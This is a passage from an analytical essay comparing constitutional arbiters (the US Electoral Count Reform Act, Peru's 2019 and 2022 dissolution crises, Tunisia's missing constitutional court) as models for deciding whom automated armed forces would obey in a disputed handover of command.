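Bauer and Goldsmith (2022) gave the main reply in *Correcting Misconceptions About the Electoral Count Reform Act*. Bob Bauer had been President Obama's White House counsel, and Jack Goldsmith a senior Justice Department lawyer under George W. Bush. They argued that a governor who certified the loser would break state law, which state courts could enforce as before. The governor would also breach the new federal duty to follow that law and violate voters' constitutional rights, which would give the winning candidate a federal claim. The 1887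 Act had relied on governors to act in good faith, an assumption they considered "no longer sound".

Muller (2022) added in *The Electoral Count Act* that most disputes would start well before the last six days. In 2020, for example, Delaware certified its electors on 18 November, almost four weeks before they met. By the final week the recounts should be over, and a court would only have to compare the certificate with the result. Courts can do this quickly. When commissioners in Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary election in June 2022, the state's supreme court ordered them to do so within about 48 hours.

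Congress partly accepted the criticism. It dropped the five-day notice for these cases and added the words "in Congress" after "conclusive", which made clear that a certificate does not bind the courts. It did not create a new right to sue. Collins wrote that the senators wanted only to speed up claims that existing law allowed.

I think the reply works against a governor who acts alone. It is weaker against a governor whose allies also control the state's highest court, because the candidate would then depend on federal judges accepting the case and finishing it within days. The Act also does not name anyone to sign a certificate if the governor defies a court order, although a federal court could probably appoint someone.

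A governor could also send no certificate. Under the Act, electors whom a state fails to appoint no longer count towards the total from which Congress calculates a majority. Muller welcomed this because it makes it less likely that nobody gets a majority, in which case the House chooses the president. But a missing certificate can also change the winner. Suppose candidate A has won 272 electors and B has won 266, and the governor of a state that gave A ten electors never certifies them. A is left with 262. The total falls to 528, so a majority is 265, and B wins with 266. A court order would prevent this only if it came in time and someone carried it out.

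### The last word moves to the judges

The Act moves the final point of capture mostly to the courts rather than removing it. Among its supporters, Muller told the senators that if courts became involved, they would "have the final word", and Bauer and Goldsmith wrote that federal courts would have the final say on a certificate's content. Under the 1887 Act, a rogue governor needed one house of Congress to back him, but now he needs judges to leave his certificate unchanged until the electors meet. A plotter without a governor's help would need judges to order a false certificate.

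Judges were probably the harder target in 2020. Trump and his supporters filed or encouraged more than 60 lawsuits, by Eisen's count, and courts dismissed all but one. Trump had appointed three of the Supreme Court's nine justices, yet the Court refused to hear Texas's lawsuit to overturn the results in four other states. But the courts' new role gives politicians a stronger reason to pack them.

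The Act also limits what captured judges could do. They can only decide which certificate a state must send, and can't name a president. They also can't open a case on their own initiative, which Venezuela's Constitutional Chamber did in January 2026. To change a national result, they would usually need close contests in states that could decide the election and someone willing to bring a case in each. A plotter who controlled the Supreme Court would still have an advantage over one who controlled a governor, because the same nine justices can review cases from every state.

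Congress can still ignore the courts under the Act. If majorities of both houses uphold an objection that a state's electors were not lawfully certified, Congress throws out their votes, even if the objection is weak. Members might also refuse to follow the Act. Sunstein (2023) called the Act "a phenomenal achievement" in *The Rule of Law v. "Party Nature"*, but Lawson and Beermann (2023) replied in *Congressional Meddling in Presidential Elections* that laws of this kind are unconstitutional. Members who wanted to set the Act aside could cite that view. Muller defends Congress's power to set counting rules in advance, and notes that successive Congresses adopted the 1887 rules before each count.

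### January 2025 and after

Congress first counted electoral votes under the new rules on 6 January 2025. Vice-President Kamala Harris, who had lost the election by 312 votes to 226, presided, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Congress finished within half an hour. Campaign Legal Center's *A Peaceful Transition* called the count a success. It was an easy test, because the loser accepted the result and no governor tried to certify the wrong electors.

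A lawsuit in Wisconsin a month earlier exposed a smaller problem. The Act had moved the electors' meeting from a Monday to a Tuesday, but Wisconsin law still required them to meet on Monday, 16 December. The state's Republican Party asked a federal court which law to follow. According to Wisconsin Watch (2024), the judge dismissed the case because everyone agreed that federal law governed. If they had disagreed and the electors had met on the wrong day, members of Congress would have had a ground for objecting to their votes.

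The state Senate had already voted 31–1 to change the date, but the Assembly never voted on the bill, according to the Associated Press article *Wisconsin Republicans will cast electoral votes for Trump* (2024). A later bill, the Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 374* (2026), is also meant to bring state law into line with the federal act. A Yale Law Journal essay, *State Implementation of the Electoral Count Reform Act* (2023), had warned that the act's success depends on states updating their election codes.

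A larger reform, the national popular vote compact, could take effect by 2028. Its member states have agreed to give their electors to whoever wins the most votes nationwide, once enough states join. Rakich (2026), in *The Electoral College could be irrelevant as soon as the 2028 election*, reports that the compact could take effect by then if Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin all join and it survives constitutional challenges. Governors would still certify electors under the 2022 Act, but each member state's certificate would depend on vote counts in every other state, so a dispute over one state's count could put every member's certificate in dispute.

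### What automated forces could borrow

The Act's sequence would suit a dispute over who takes command when a president's term ends. The speaker of parliament would certify the winner, and the supreme court would have six days to order a different certificate. The forces would then treat the result as final, so they would know whom to obey on the first day of the new term. Plotters who captured only the speaker would fail if the court corrected the certificate in time. If the court was slow or short of judges, the speaker's certificate would stand, whereas requiring both institutions to agree could leave the forces without an answer.

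This arrangement protects against a bad speaker much better than against a bad court, because a bad court could overrule an honest speaker. Designers could reduce that danger by copying the limits on American judges, so that the court could act only on a candidate's complaint and only to correct the certificate to match the published count.

They could also make the speaker's task as mechanical as possible. *Certifying Election Results* (Muller, 2026) compares an official who certifies an election to a worker who fits windscreen wipers at the end of an assembly line. The worker can stop the line if a car arrives without doors, but doesn't take the engine apart. An official with so little discretion has few excuses for delay, and a court can spot a false certificate quickly.

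Another useful feature predates the 2022 Act. Each state's electors sign six copies of their votes. One goes to the vice-president, two to the state's chief election officer, two to the national archivist and one to a federal judge. If none has reached Washington by late December, officials there must ask the state for its copy and send a messenger for the judge's. Raiders like those in Guinea-Bissau would have to reach several places to destroy the record.

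### A coup has no calendar

An American governor can't choose when to start a dispute. Everyone knows the dates years ahead, so candidates can hire lawyers and courts can keep judges free. The outgoing president remains in command until 20 January, so the forces have an undisputed commander while the judges work. In a coup, the forces need to know immediately who commands them. President Yoon could have emptied South Korea's parliament in two hours, before a six-day review began.

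A deadline can even help plotters. If a certificate becomes final after six days unless a court replaces it, they can file a false one and detain the judges for a week. The Act doesn't prevent this, because it relies on courts being able to sit. It changed the rules that Trump's lawyers had tried to exploit, but it didn't make it harder for a crowd to reach the people counting the votes.

Designers could pause the review period whenever the judges can't meet freely, but the forces would then need someone to tell them that the judges were captives, which was the difficulty in Myanmar. Designers could instead let a certificate lapse unless the court confirms it. Plotters trying to install a new commander would then gain nothing by detaining the judges, but a president whom parliament had lawfully removed could stay in command by detaining them. A week's review is therefore safest for scheduled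 handovers. For a sudden claim to command, the forces need a rule that works within hours and gives no advantage to anyone who prevents the reviewers from meeting.

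## Peru, 2019 and 2022: when institutions split and when they agree

A concurrence rule is one way to handle a sudden claim to command. Automated forces would act only when a set number of separate institutions agreed, so plotters would have to capture more than one of them. The drawback is that the rule doesn't settle who commands the forces while the institutions disagree.

Two presidents of Peru, three years apart, announced that they were dissolving Congress, and both claimed support from the same article of the constitution. Institutions split over the first announcement, in September 2019. Congress resisted Martín Vizcarra, the Constitutional Tribunal took more than three months to rule, and he prevailed. In December 2022 almost every institution rejected Pedro Castillo's announcement at once, and police arrested him about two hours after he made it.

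### Vizcarra closes Congress

Article 134 lets the president dissolve Congress if it has censured two cabinets or denied them its confidence. Congress, which Keiko Fujimori's Popular Force party dominated, had denied confidence to one cabinet in September 2017, under Vizcarra's predecessor.

On 30 September 2019 Congress was about to replace six of the Tribunal's seven judges. The prime minister, Salvador del Solar, asked for a vote of confidence on a bill to change how Congress chose them, and wanted it to stop the selection in the meantime. Congress went ahead and elected one new judge. Later that day it voted to grant confidence, but Vizcarra argued that Congress had already denied confidence in practice by electing the judge. He counted this as the second denial and dissolved Congress.

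Members of Congress refused to recognise the dissolution, declared Vizcarra suspended and named the second vice-president, Mercedes Aráoz, as interim president. Two people now claimed the office that commands the army. That night the heads of the armed forces and police met Vizcarra and publicly recognised him as president. Aráoz gave up her claim the next day.

On 14 January 2020, 106 days after Congress was dissolved, the Tribunal announced that it had found the dissolution lawful by a vote of 4–3. Twelve days later voters elected a new Congress, and Popular Force lost most of its seats.

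The commanders had therefore settled the dispute on the first evening, without waiting for a judge to rule. They backed a president whose legal argument three of seven judges later rejected.

### Two hours in December 2022

Castillo narrowly beat Fujimori in the 2021 election and faced a hostile Congress from the start. Congress can remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", a vague ground, with 87 of its 130 votes. Members had tried twice to remove him, and Congress was due to debate a third motion at 15:00 on 7 December 2022.

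| Peruvian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:40 | Castillo announces in a broadcast that he is dissolving Congress |
| Over the next hour or so | Ministers resign, and the Tribunal and other institutions reject the announcement |
| 13:05 | Congress opens a session and then votes to remove him |
| About 13:42 | Police notify Castillo that he is under arrest |
| After 15:00 | The first vice-president, Dina Boluarte, takes the oath as president |

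The times of the broadcast and arrest come from Corte Suprema's *Auto que resuelve el requerimiento de detención judicial en caso de flagrancia* (2022), a judge's order issued the next day. In the same speech, Castillo also declared a curfew and an emergency government, called elections for a Congress that would write a new constitution, and said he would reorganise the justice system, so he had threatened most of the institutions that could rule against him.

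Accounts differ on who rejected the speech first. In some, the first ministers resigned within moments. *Ataques a periodistas durante la cobertura de las movilizaciones sociales* (2022), a report by the journalists' association ANP, places protests by state institutions and civil groups first, then the armed forces' refusal, then the resignations. The Tribunal declared that nobody owed obedience to a usurping government and that the armed forces could restore constitutional order. AS/COA's *Primer* (2022) lists the head of the army among those who resigned in protest, but he had submitted his resignation the day before the speech.

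In a joint statement, the armed forces and police professed respect for the constitutional order and said they would not obey acts contrary to it, according to The Rio Times' *Peruvian armed forces reject coup d'état by leftist president Pedro Castillo*. They cited Article 134, which allows the president to dissolve Congress only after it has censured or denied confidence to two cabinets.

In Congress, 110 members answered the roll call, above the quorum of 63. The official record, Congreso de la República's *25.ª sesión (Vespertina)* (2023), shows that several members of Perú Libre, the party that had nominated Castillo for president, voted to remove him. The motion passed by 101 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions.

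Castillo had by then left the palace for the Mexican embassy. He later said he only wanted to leave his family there. The head of his escort had the car taken to a police headquarters instead, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Pedro Castillo, aislado tras el autogolpe*.

The quick agreement settled who commanded the army, but Castillo's supporters protested for weeks, and soldiers killed demonstrators in Ayacucho that month. Mexico, Colombia and several other governments in the region kept treating him as president.

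### The conviction and the appeal

A court sentenced Castillo in November 2025 to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion, according to Gestión's *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena* (2026). Peruvian law defines rebellion as taking up arms to change the form of government. Castillo's lawyers had argued from the first hearing that nobody took up arms and that Congress never stopped working.

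In July 2026, the Constitutional Tribunal refused to annul Castillo's trial, Vega reports in *Pedro Castillo* (2026). In a statement quoted in Crónica Viva's *Pedro Castillo pide declarar ante la Corte Suprema* (2026), Castillo complained that his ordinary appeal had been at the Supreme Court since January. He also cited a United Nations working group that had called his detention arbitrary.

The Supreme Court admitted the appeal on 22 October 2026 and asked prosecutors to document when and why they had stopped investigating Castillo for conspiracy. Romero Calle's *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena de cárcel al expresidente* (2026) reports that the judges are inclined to annul the conviction over this and order a new trial. The Rio Times' *Peru Court Reportedly May Void Coup Verdict* (2026) stresses that they have not ruled. As of 18 November, they had still not held the appeal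 hearing, according to Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026). Fujimori has been president since July, so annulling the conviction would benefit her old opponent.

### A concurrence rule in 2022

Suppose Peru's armed forces had been automated and would accept a new commander only if Congress and the Constitutional Tribunal both rejected the old one. On 7 December 2022, both had rejected President Pedro Castillo by early afternoon, so the automated forces would have sided against him, as the human commanders did.

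How quickly the institutions agreed depends on what counts as agreement. The Tribunal's judges had issued a statement without hearing a case. They did not give a formal judgment until May 2023, when they rejected Castillo's argument that Congress had denied confidence to his cabinet in November 2022. Forces that insisted on a formal judgment would have waited five months.

Congress had also taken shortcuts. Without waiting for the debate planned for 15:00, its president, José Williams, proposed a new resolution that cited the attempted dissolution. He offered each party's spokesperson three minutes to speak, but nobody did, although the resolution refers to a debate. Castillo had no chance to defend himself. His defenders point out that the standing orders require four-fifths of members, or 104, to agree before Congress can skip the usual waiting period for a removal, and only 101 had voted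 to remove him. His lawyers also argued that Congress should have lifted his immunity before police arrested him.

Williams relied on the clause under which nobody owes obedience to a usurper, and members had good reason to hurry because the president had just announced that he was closing Congress. But machines that enforced the standing orders could have rejected the vote and kept obeying Castillo. If they ignored those orders, though, they would also accept a rushed vote when no president had attacked anyone. Congress had used the moral incapacity clause against Vizcarra in November 2020, and mass protests forced his successor to resign within a week.

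The forces' default state would have mattered in 2022 as well, because Castillo was still the lawful commander when he finished speaking, and Congress did not open for another 85 minutes. The journalist Ricardo Uceda reports that Castillo told the police chief to clear Congress and arrest the attorney general, and that the police command decided not to comply. An automated force that obeyed him until the two institutions had agreed could have cleared the chamber first, as in the South Korean case. A concurrence rule therefore needs the same protection for the legislature as a single-arbiter rule, and the court needs that protection too.

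### A concurrence rule in 2019

In 2019 the same rule would have produced a deadlock. Congress named Aráoz on the first day, but the Tribunal took the other side when it ruled 106 days later, so the two institutions never agreed. Only the election of a new Congress could have ended the disagreement.

The forces could not even have been sure that they were waiting for the right two institutions. Congress had the power to suspend Vizcarra that evening if his dissolution of it was unlawful, but not otherwise. The forces would have needed to know whether the dissolution was lawful before they could count Congress's vote.

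Whoever chose the default state would therefore have chosen the winner, at least until January. Forces that continued to obey the last undisputed commander would have kept Vizcarra in charge, as the generals did. If the forces had obeyed nobody, Peru would have had no usable army for more than three months, and the dispute would have been left to the police and the crowds.

A default that preserved everything as it stood on the morning of 30 September could have favored Congress, though it looks more neutral. Vizcarra would have stayed in command and Congress would have stayed open until the Tribunal ruled. Congress could have used that time to finish replacing six of the seven judges, and its new appointees would then have decided whether the dissolution was lawful.

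Peru's constitution limits how long a president can benefit from a deadlock. If he dissolves Congress, he must hold a congressional election within four months, or the old Congress gets its powers back. Vizcarra held his election with a few days to spare. Automated forces could follow a rule like this without a ruling from anyone, since they would only have to check the date and whether an election had taken place. They would still rely on the electoral authorities to confirm the election, and four months is a long time for a president to govern without a legislature watching him.

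### Did the agreement stop Castillo?

Castillo was in a poor position to stage a self-coup. He had gone through five cabinets in under a year and a half, prosecutors had six investigations open against him, and his approval rating had fallen to about 20% earlier that year. He had also prepared little. By Uceda's account, his chief adviser brought him the final draft of his defence against removal at 11:37, three minutes before the broadcast, when he already had a different text to read. His lawyers later pointed out that he had issued no written order. Machines that checked for a signed decree would not have acted on the speech, whatever Congress and the Tribunal thought of it.

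Castillo still had some support in Congress and among the public. By all counts the removal motion was going to fail that afternoon, according to Primicias' *Así fue el 'suicidio político' del expresidente de Perú, Pedro Castillo* (2022). The previous attempt, in March, had won only 55 votes. His speech united Congress against him, and some members who had protected him until then voted to remove him. In a poll by the Institute of Peruvian Studies, 44% of respondents agreed with his attempt to dissolve Congress.

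The armed forces seem to have decided what to do before any other institution took a position. On 6 December the head of the Joint Command, General Manuel Gómez de la Torre, called in the chiefs of the three services, warned them of a coming conflict, and told them that he was responsible and that there were no other orders. The Tribunal's statement and the vote in Congress came later, so neither can have caused this, though the commanders might have expected both. Their joint statement relied on the text of Article 134, not on any institution's decision.

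Agreement among the institutions probably did more to steady the lower ranks. According to the news site Monitoreamos, some police officers did obey orders to disrupt the work of Congress, and a judge cited this as his reason for strongly suspecting the former minister Willy Huerta. If the ministers had stayed and the Tribunal had kept quiet, more officers might have obeyed. In Singh's terms, after an hour of public refusals, every officer could see that the others expected Castillo to lose.

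An older Peruvian case suggests that agreement between institutions is not enough by itself. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori, Keiko's father, closed Congress and purged the courts with the army's support. Legislators declared him removed and swore in a vice-president, but he stayed in power. In 1992, 2019 and 2022, the side that the commanders backed won. Castillo's failure is therefore better evidence that he lacked the generals' support than of what institutions can do when they agree.

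Automated forces hard-coded with a concurrence rule would have abandoned Fujimori in 1992 once Congress and the constitutional court had both rejected him, if members and judges could have met before he shut them out. Without such a rule, agreement between the two institutions lacked that force. The 1992 case therefore counts against the claim that hard-coding makes coups easier. It does so more strongly than the 2022 case, because in 2022 human soldiers refused to support the coup anyway.

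### How separate were Congress and the Tribunal?

A second institution adds protection only if plotters can't capture it by capturing the first. In Peru, Congress elects all seven of the Tribunal's judges. It replaced six of them in May 2022, seven months before Castillo's speech. Critics said the process lacked transparency and expected the new judges to serve Congress's interests. So when the Tribunal and Congress both rejected Castillo, the Tribunal's view was not much of an independent check on Congress's.

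The change of judges also seems to have changed the law. In 2020 the Tribunal accepted that Congress could deny confidence by its conduct, regardless of its formal vote. In May 2023 the new judges ruled that only Congress could decide whether it had denied confidence. Under that ruling, Vizcarra could hardly have dissolved Congress lawfully in 2019.

If Congress had finished choosing judges before Vizcarra acted, a Tribunal with six new members might have sided with Congress within days. A concurrence rule would then have handed the army to Aráoz because Congress had captured the Tribunal, so designers can't treat a fast agreement as a sign that the rule is working. The deadlock of 2019 arose partly because the Tribunal's judges still owed nothing to the Congress that was trying to replace them. But the judges also had an interest of their own, since the dissolution kept six of them in their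 seats.

This does not mean that the rejection of Castillo was manufactured. His ministers resigned, his vice-president turned against him, and members of the party that had nominated him voted for his removal. Congress had chosen none of them, and most had something to lose if he fell. Their refusal to support him is more convincing than the Tribunal's, but a concurrence rule that counted only Congress and the Tribunal would have excluded it.

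The Supreme Court would have been a better partner for Congress than the Tribunal, because its judges are appointed by a separate body, the National Board of Justice. The court also opposed Castillo in 2022, so the forces would have had the same answer from two institutions with different appointers. Designers would then have to keep Congress from gaining control of the board.

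## Tunisia, 2021: an emergency power with no court to review it

While Peruvians waited 106 days for a court to decide whether Vizcarra had lawfully dissolved Congress, Tunisia had no functioning constitutional court to review President Kais Saied's suspension of parliament on 25 July 2021. The 2014 constitution gave such a court the power to review emergency measures, but by 2021 parliament had elected only one of its twelve judges and it had never sat.

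Nobody disputed that Saied was commander-in-chief. The dispute was about what he could order the army to do.

### What Article 80 allowed

Article 80 let the president take exceptional measures if an imminent danger to the country's institutions, security or independence kept the state from functioning normally. He first had to consult the prime minister and the speaker of parliament, and inform the president of the Constitutional Court. The article did not let him dissolve parliament (The National, *What is Article 80 of Tunisia's constitution*, 2021), which had to remain in continuous session while the measures lasted.

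After 30 days, the speaker or any 30 of the 217 members could ask the Court whether the danger still existed, and the Court had 15 days to answer. Even on paper this check was slow, since members could not have gone to the Court before 24 August 2021 and might have waited until 8 September for a ruling. They could ask only whether the danger continued, not whether closing parliament had been lawful on the first day.

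### Why nobody formed the Court

Tunisians adopted the constitution three years after overthrowing the dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. In *The Alchemists*, Daly cites Tunisia as a recent example of states leaving dictatorship and putting their faith in courts. People expect constitutional judges to apply the new constitution and also to build democracy by policing politicians. Daly calls this a "court obsession" and thinks scholars still understand the judges' role poorly.

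The constitution gave politicians until October 2015 to set up the Court, but they did not pass the necessary law until December. Under the Journal Officiel de la République Tunisienne's *Loi organique n° 2015-50 du 3 décembre 2015* (2015), parliament elects four judges, the president chooses four, and the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversees judges' careers, elects four. The Court decides by an absolute majority of its members, so a president with the support of all four of his appointees would still need three more votes. This made the Court hard to pack, but any of the three appointers could keep it from forming.

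Parliament had to choose its members of the Court first, and each candidate needed the votes of two-thirds of parliament, or 145 members, in a secret ballot. Inkyfada's *Without a Constitutional Court, "We Have No Defence Against Authoritarianism"* (2021) reports that the parties agreed on four names in 2017 and announced them to the press. At the last moment Nidaa Tounes, and probably its coalition partner Ennahda, went back on the deal. In 2018 the judge Raoudha Ouersighni became the only candidate to win enough votes. The parties changed the list of candidates three more times without electing anyone else. In July 2019 the parliamentary session ended before the last round of voting, and a year later a party's sit-in stopped another vote. By late 2020 parliament had postponed bills on the Court for the eighth time in five years, according to IRI's *Tunisia Needs a Constitutional Court as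 Soon as Possible*.

Mohamed Fadhel Mahfoudh argues in Verfassungsblog's *Tunisia's Missing Court* (2025) that the rules caused an unintended deadlock because too many bodies shared the appointments and the threshold was too high.

Mahdi Elleuch, a parliamentary observer interviewed by Inkyfada, blames the two governing parties. In 2017 parliament easily elected three members of the election commission, who also needed 145 votes each, and then got stuck over the commission's president, who needed only 109. Elleuch thinks the majority never wanted a court that might rule against it, and that the secret ballot hid who had broken the deal.

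His comparison is good evidence that the threshold alone did not prevent agreement, but it doesn't prove the motive. The two parties had won 155 seats between them in 2014, but Nidaa Tounes had since lost so many members that they needed allies to reach two-thirds. The coalition also tried to change the law so that it could nominate Habib Khedher, the nephew of Ennahda's leader, which looks more like an attempt to get a friendly Court than to have none.

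In March 2021 parliament voted to lower the threshold to three-fifths, or 131 votes. Saied refused to sign the bill because the deadline for setting up the Court had passed in 2015. On that reasoning, the Court could be set up only through a constitutional amendment, and parliament could not amend the constitution without the Court. Democracy Reporting International's *Les effets de l’absence de la Cour constitutionnelle pendant la législature 2014-2019* (2019) had already listed the inability to amend the constitution among the effects of the Court's absence. The Ennahda member Emad al-Khamiri complained that Saied was acting as if Tunisia no longer needed the Court, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Tunisian Govt Defies Saied*.

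Saied could have obstructed the Court even after signing. Under the 2015 law, its judges take office by presidential decree and swear their oath before the president. Earlier in 2021 he had refused to swear in ministers whom parliament had approved.

### Soldiers at the gate

In *Tunisian Democracy at a Crossroads*, Grewal (2019) judged that a popular strongman was more likely than a military coup to end Tunisian democracy, and urged politicians to form the Court before that year's elections. They didn't, and in October 2019 Saied, a constitutional law lecturer without a party, won the presidency by a landslide.

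By the spring of 2021, Saied and his prime minister, Hichem Mechichi, disagreed about who commanded the police. Saied claimed that his command of the armed forces also covered the internal security forces, which answered to Mechichi's government. One of the Court's jobs was to settle disputes between the two offices. A provisional body had stood in for it since 2014 but could rule only on draft laws, according to Brookings' *Tunisia needs a constitutional court*.

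On the evening of 25 July, after a day of protests over the pandemic and the economy, Saied invoked Article 80. He dismissed Mechichi, suspended parliament for 30 days and lifted its members' immunity. The article barred him from dissolving parliament but not, he argued, from freezing its work. He said he had consulted the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, who also led Ennahda, but Ghannouchi denied it. Troops surrounded parliament that night, and in the early hours they turned Ghannouchi away at the gate.

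Saied's reading of the emergency power was weak, since a frozen parliament can hardly be in the continuous session the constitution required, but no judge had the power to reject it. Davidson and colleagues worry about loopholes of this sort.

If Tunisia's forces had been automated and hard-coded to defer to the Constitutional Court, they would have had no court to defer to, so their actions would have depended on their default setting. Forces that obeyed the president by default would have closed the gate of parliament, as the soldiers did, while forces bound to the text of Article 80 might have let the members in. Following the text literally would have worked better here than in Honduras, where it could have removed an elected president without a trial.

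### Rule by decree

Saied extended the suspension indefinitely on the night of 23 August, a few hours before members could first have petitioned the Court. On 22 September he issued Order 117, which let him legislate by decree, barred courts from annulling his decrees and abolished the provisional body.

In February 2022, President Kais Saied dissolved the Supreme Judicial Council, which would have elected a third of the Constitutional Court, and replaced it with a provisional council, some of whose members he chose. That June he gave himself the power to dismiss judges and removed 57 of them.

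Parliament tried to resist Saied as a body once, on 30 March 2022, when 116 of its members voted in an online session to repeal the exceptional measures. Meeting online let them avoid the soldiers at the gate, but the army did not take orders from parliament, and Saied dissolved parliament within hours. Automated forces that deferred to a parliamentary majority would have stopped enforcing his measures that day.

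Like Colonel Randrianirina in Madagascar, Saied used troops first and dealt with the judges afterwards, so his coup is little evidence that plotters target an arbiter before they use force. His earlier refusal to sign the bill on the Court fits that claim better, though it doesn't show that he was already planning to suspend parliament.

He then replaced the constitution. He cited both the existing constitution and Order 117 as legal grounds in the order that published his draft, the Tunisian Presidency's *أمر رئاسي عدد 578 لسنة 2022* (2022). Voters approved the draft on 25 July 2022, with a turnout of about 30%. According to its preamble, rulers had misused a fair number of Tunisia's earlier texts to obtain a formal and specious legitimacy. This wording comes from the French text on FAOLEX, a United Nations database of laws.

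### Is there a Court now?

Tunisia still has no Constitutional Court. The constitution in Constitute Project's *Tunisia 2022* (2022) provides for one with nine judges, three each from the Court of Cassation, the Administrative Court and the Court of Accounts. They are chosen by seniority, so nobody has to agree on names any more. The president must still issue the order appointing them, and Mahfoudh wrote in September 2025 that Saied had not done so. Seniority also protects a court less than it seems to, because a president who can dismiss judges can move loyal ones up the list.

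Even if Saied appointed the Court's judges, they could not review an emergency. Article 96 of the new constitution keeps the ban on dissolving parliament during exceptional measures, but drops the Court's review after 30 days and the requirement that parliament stay in continuous session. The measures end when their causes end, and the constitution names nobody except the president to decide when that is.

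The missing Court also leaves no one to succeed the army's supreme commander, the head of state. If the president dies or resigns, Article 109 makes the president of the Constitutional Court acting head of state for 45 to 90 days, but the Court has no president. There was no Court either when President Beji Caid Essebsi died in July 2019, and the speaker of parliament took over within hours, although the 2014 constitution required the Court to declare the vacancy first. Nobody objected, because everyone knew that the speaker was next in line. If Saied died, nobody would be next in line, so automated forces would need a default for that situation.

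Members of parliament have proposed a bill to set up the Court. On 17 February 2026, members of parliament's General Legislation Committee welcomed filling the seats by seniority because it would prevent another political fight over them, according to the committee's minutes. One member noticed that the bill neither repealed the 2015 law, which is still in force, nor mentioned the Court president's role as acting head of state. Members were still calling for the Court in the budget debate on 9 November 2026, when one of them, Thabet El Abed, complained that "the laws exist, but the institutions are absent" (Fethi, 2026, *Budget 2027*).

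Saied continues to issue decree-laws. He adopted four on 30 September 2026, including one that changes the law on the election authority. The International Commission of Jurists considers that these decrees further erode the separation of powers (*Tunisia*, 2026).

### Missing arbiters, postponed questions and hidden rules

The 2014 constitution assigned the review of emergencies to the Court, but politicians failed to fill the Court's seats. Tunisia is therefore direct evidence of what happens when an arbiter is missing through neglect, although some parties may have preferred it missing.

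Constitutional drafters sometimes postpone a question on purpose. Dixon and Ginsburg (2011), in *Deciding not to Decide*, describe two methods, vague wording and "by law" clauses, which make a subject constitutional but leave almost everything about it to later legislators. India's constitution, for example, directs the state to work towards a single civil code for people of all religions, but sets no date. Postponement lets people adopt a constitution together despite a question they would never have agreed on, and leaves that question to successors who may know more. It also gives those who might have lost the argument a reason to keep taking part, since they could still win it later.

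Michael Foley argues in *The Silence of Constitutions* (1989) that some questions about ultimate authority cause no trouble only because everyone tacitly agrees not to press them. He calls these gaps "abeyances" and doesn't think better drafting would cure them. One of his examples is England under Charles I, where king and parliament came to demand definite answers about powers that earlier generations had left undefined. If Foley is right, an arbiter that is always ready to rule on such questions could do harm by giving each side a reason to raise them.

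Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, find that courts in Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia have also postponed questions, partly to wait for political conditions that allow effective review. They warn that delay may only put off an inevitable conflict.

There is also a Tunisian argument for waiting. Brookings suggests that if Ben Ali's Constitutional Council had survived the revolution, it might have dissolved the assembly writing the 2014 constitution after that assembly overran its promised year. But the same Council had been useful in January 2011. The day after Ben Ali fled, it ruled the presidency permanently vacant, and the prime minister, who had claimed to be acting president, gave way to the speaker of parliament.

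When drafters leave a question for legislators to settle later, the country can end up without an arbiter if nothing happens when the legislators miss the deadline. Tunisia's drafters set a deadline but no consequence for missing it. In Peru, by contrast, the old Congress returns if a president misses the deadline for electing a new one. Tunisia's drafters could have let the judicial council and the president fill their combined eight seats once parliament was late, which would have given the Court more than the seven judges it needs to sit.

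Postponement also suits some questions better than others. Indian politicians can argue about a common civil code for decades while people marry and inherit under different religious laws, but the question of whether a president may order soldiers to close parliament has to be answered once a president gives that order.

Everyone knew that no court could overrule Saied, so his success is not evidence about whether keeping a rule secret or vague would deter plotters. That strategy, whether used with human forces or built into AI systems, depends on plotters believing that some institution's decision will count without knowing which one.

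### Who benefits from silence?

In July 2021 the absence of a court ruling helped President Kais Saied, who already commanded the army. His soldiers had closed parliament, and it stayed closed because nobody else could order them to reopen it.

Before the 2021 emergency, the lack of a constitutional court had helped other people. The parties in parliament governed for six years without a court that could strike down laws already in force. Mechichi kept control of the police while no one ruled on who commanded them, because his government ran the interior ministry. The lack of a ruling seems to favour whoever already controls what is in dispute, and a commander-in-chief can take control of more than anyone else can.

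Stronger parties might have made Saied's takeover harder. Ennahda was the largest party in parliament but held only about a quarter of the seats, and few supporters joined Ghannouchi outside the gates. In South Korea, the main opposition party could get most of its members into the chamber within two hours. But strong parties can also delay the creation of a court. Nidaa Tounes and Ennahda together held two-thirds of the seats in 2015 and still took until December to pass the law on the Court. If a strong party had backed Saied, he could have filled the Court with allies, as Chávez's movement did in Venezuela.

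A reluctant army would probably have mattered more. Ben Ali also commanded the armed forces, and they did not save him in January 2011. If officers had refused to block parliament's gate ten years later, it could have met, and Saied could not have enforced his reading of Article 80. In 2022, Peruvian commanders cited the text of their constitution when they refused to help Castillo, without waiting for a court. Tunisian officers could have cited Article 80 in the same way. One reason they didn't may be that Saied, unlike Castillo, was popular, and crowds celebrated in the streets that night.

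If the armed forces were automated, the lack of a court ruling would help a sitting commander even more than it helped Saied. A ban on surrounding the legislature, which could also have helped in South Korea, would at least have let Tunisia's parliament meet.

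## One arbiter, several in agreement, or deliberate ambiguity: a comparison

Designers of automated forces could name one arbiter, require several institutions to agree (a concurrence rule), or leave unstated which institution's decision will count (deliberate ambiguity). The table sorts the historical cases by what happened to the arbiter and when.

| Case | What happened to the arbiter | Timing | Outcome |
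|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, from 2004 | Capture of membership | Years before the court had to decide who was president | The governing movement kept power |
| Honduras, 2012 | Capture of membership | No coup under way | The new judges later lifted the ban on re-election |
| El Salvador, 2021 | Capture of membership | No coup under way | The new judges allowed the president a second term in a row |
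| Madagascar, 2025 | Capture of membership | Two months after the coup | The colonel kept power |
| Togo, 2005 | Capture of procedure | Just after the president's death | The president's son took office |
| Myanmar, 2021 | Capture of procedure | The same day as the arrests | The army took power |
| South Korea, 2024 | Attempted capture of procedure | While members gathered to vote | The attempt failed |
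| United States, 2020–21 | Attempted capture of procedure | Before the handover of command, without troops | The attempt failed |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Capture of the message | At the start of the coup | The coup failed in three days |
| Turkey, 2016 | Capture of the message | During the coup | The coup failed overnight |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2025 | Raiders kept it from deciding | The day of the coup | A general took office |
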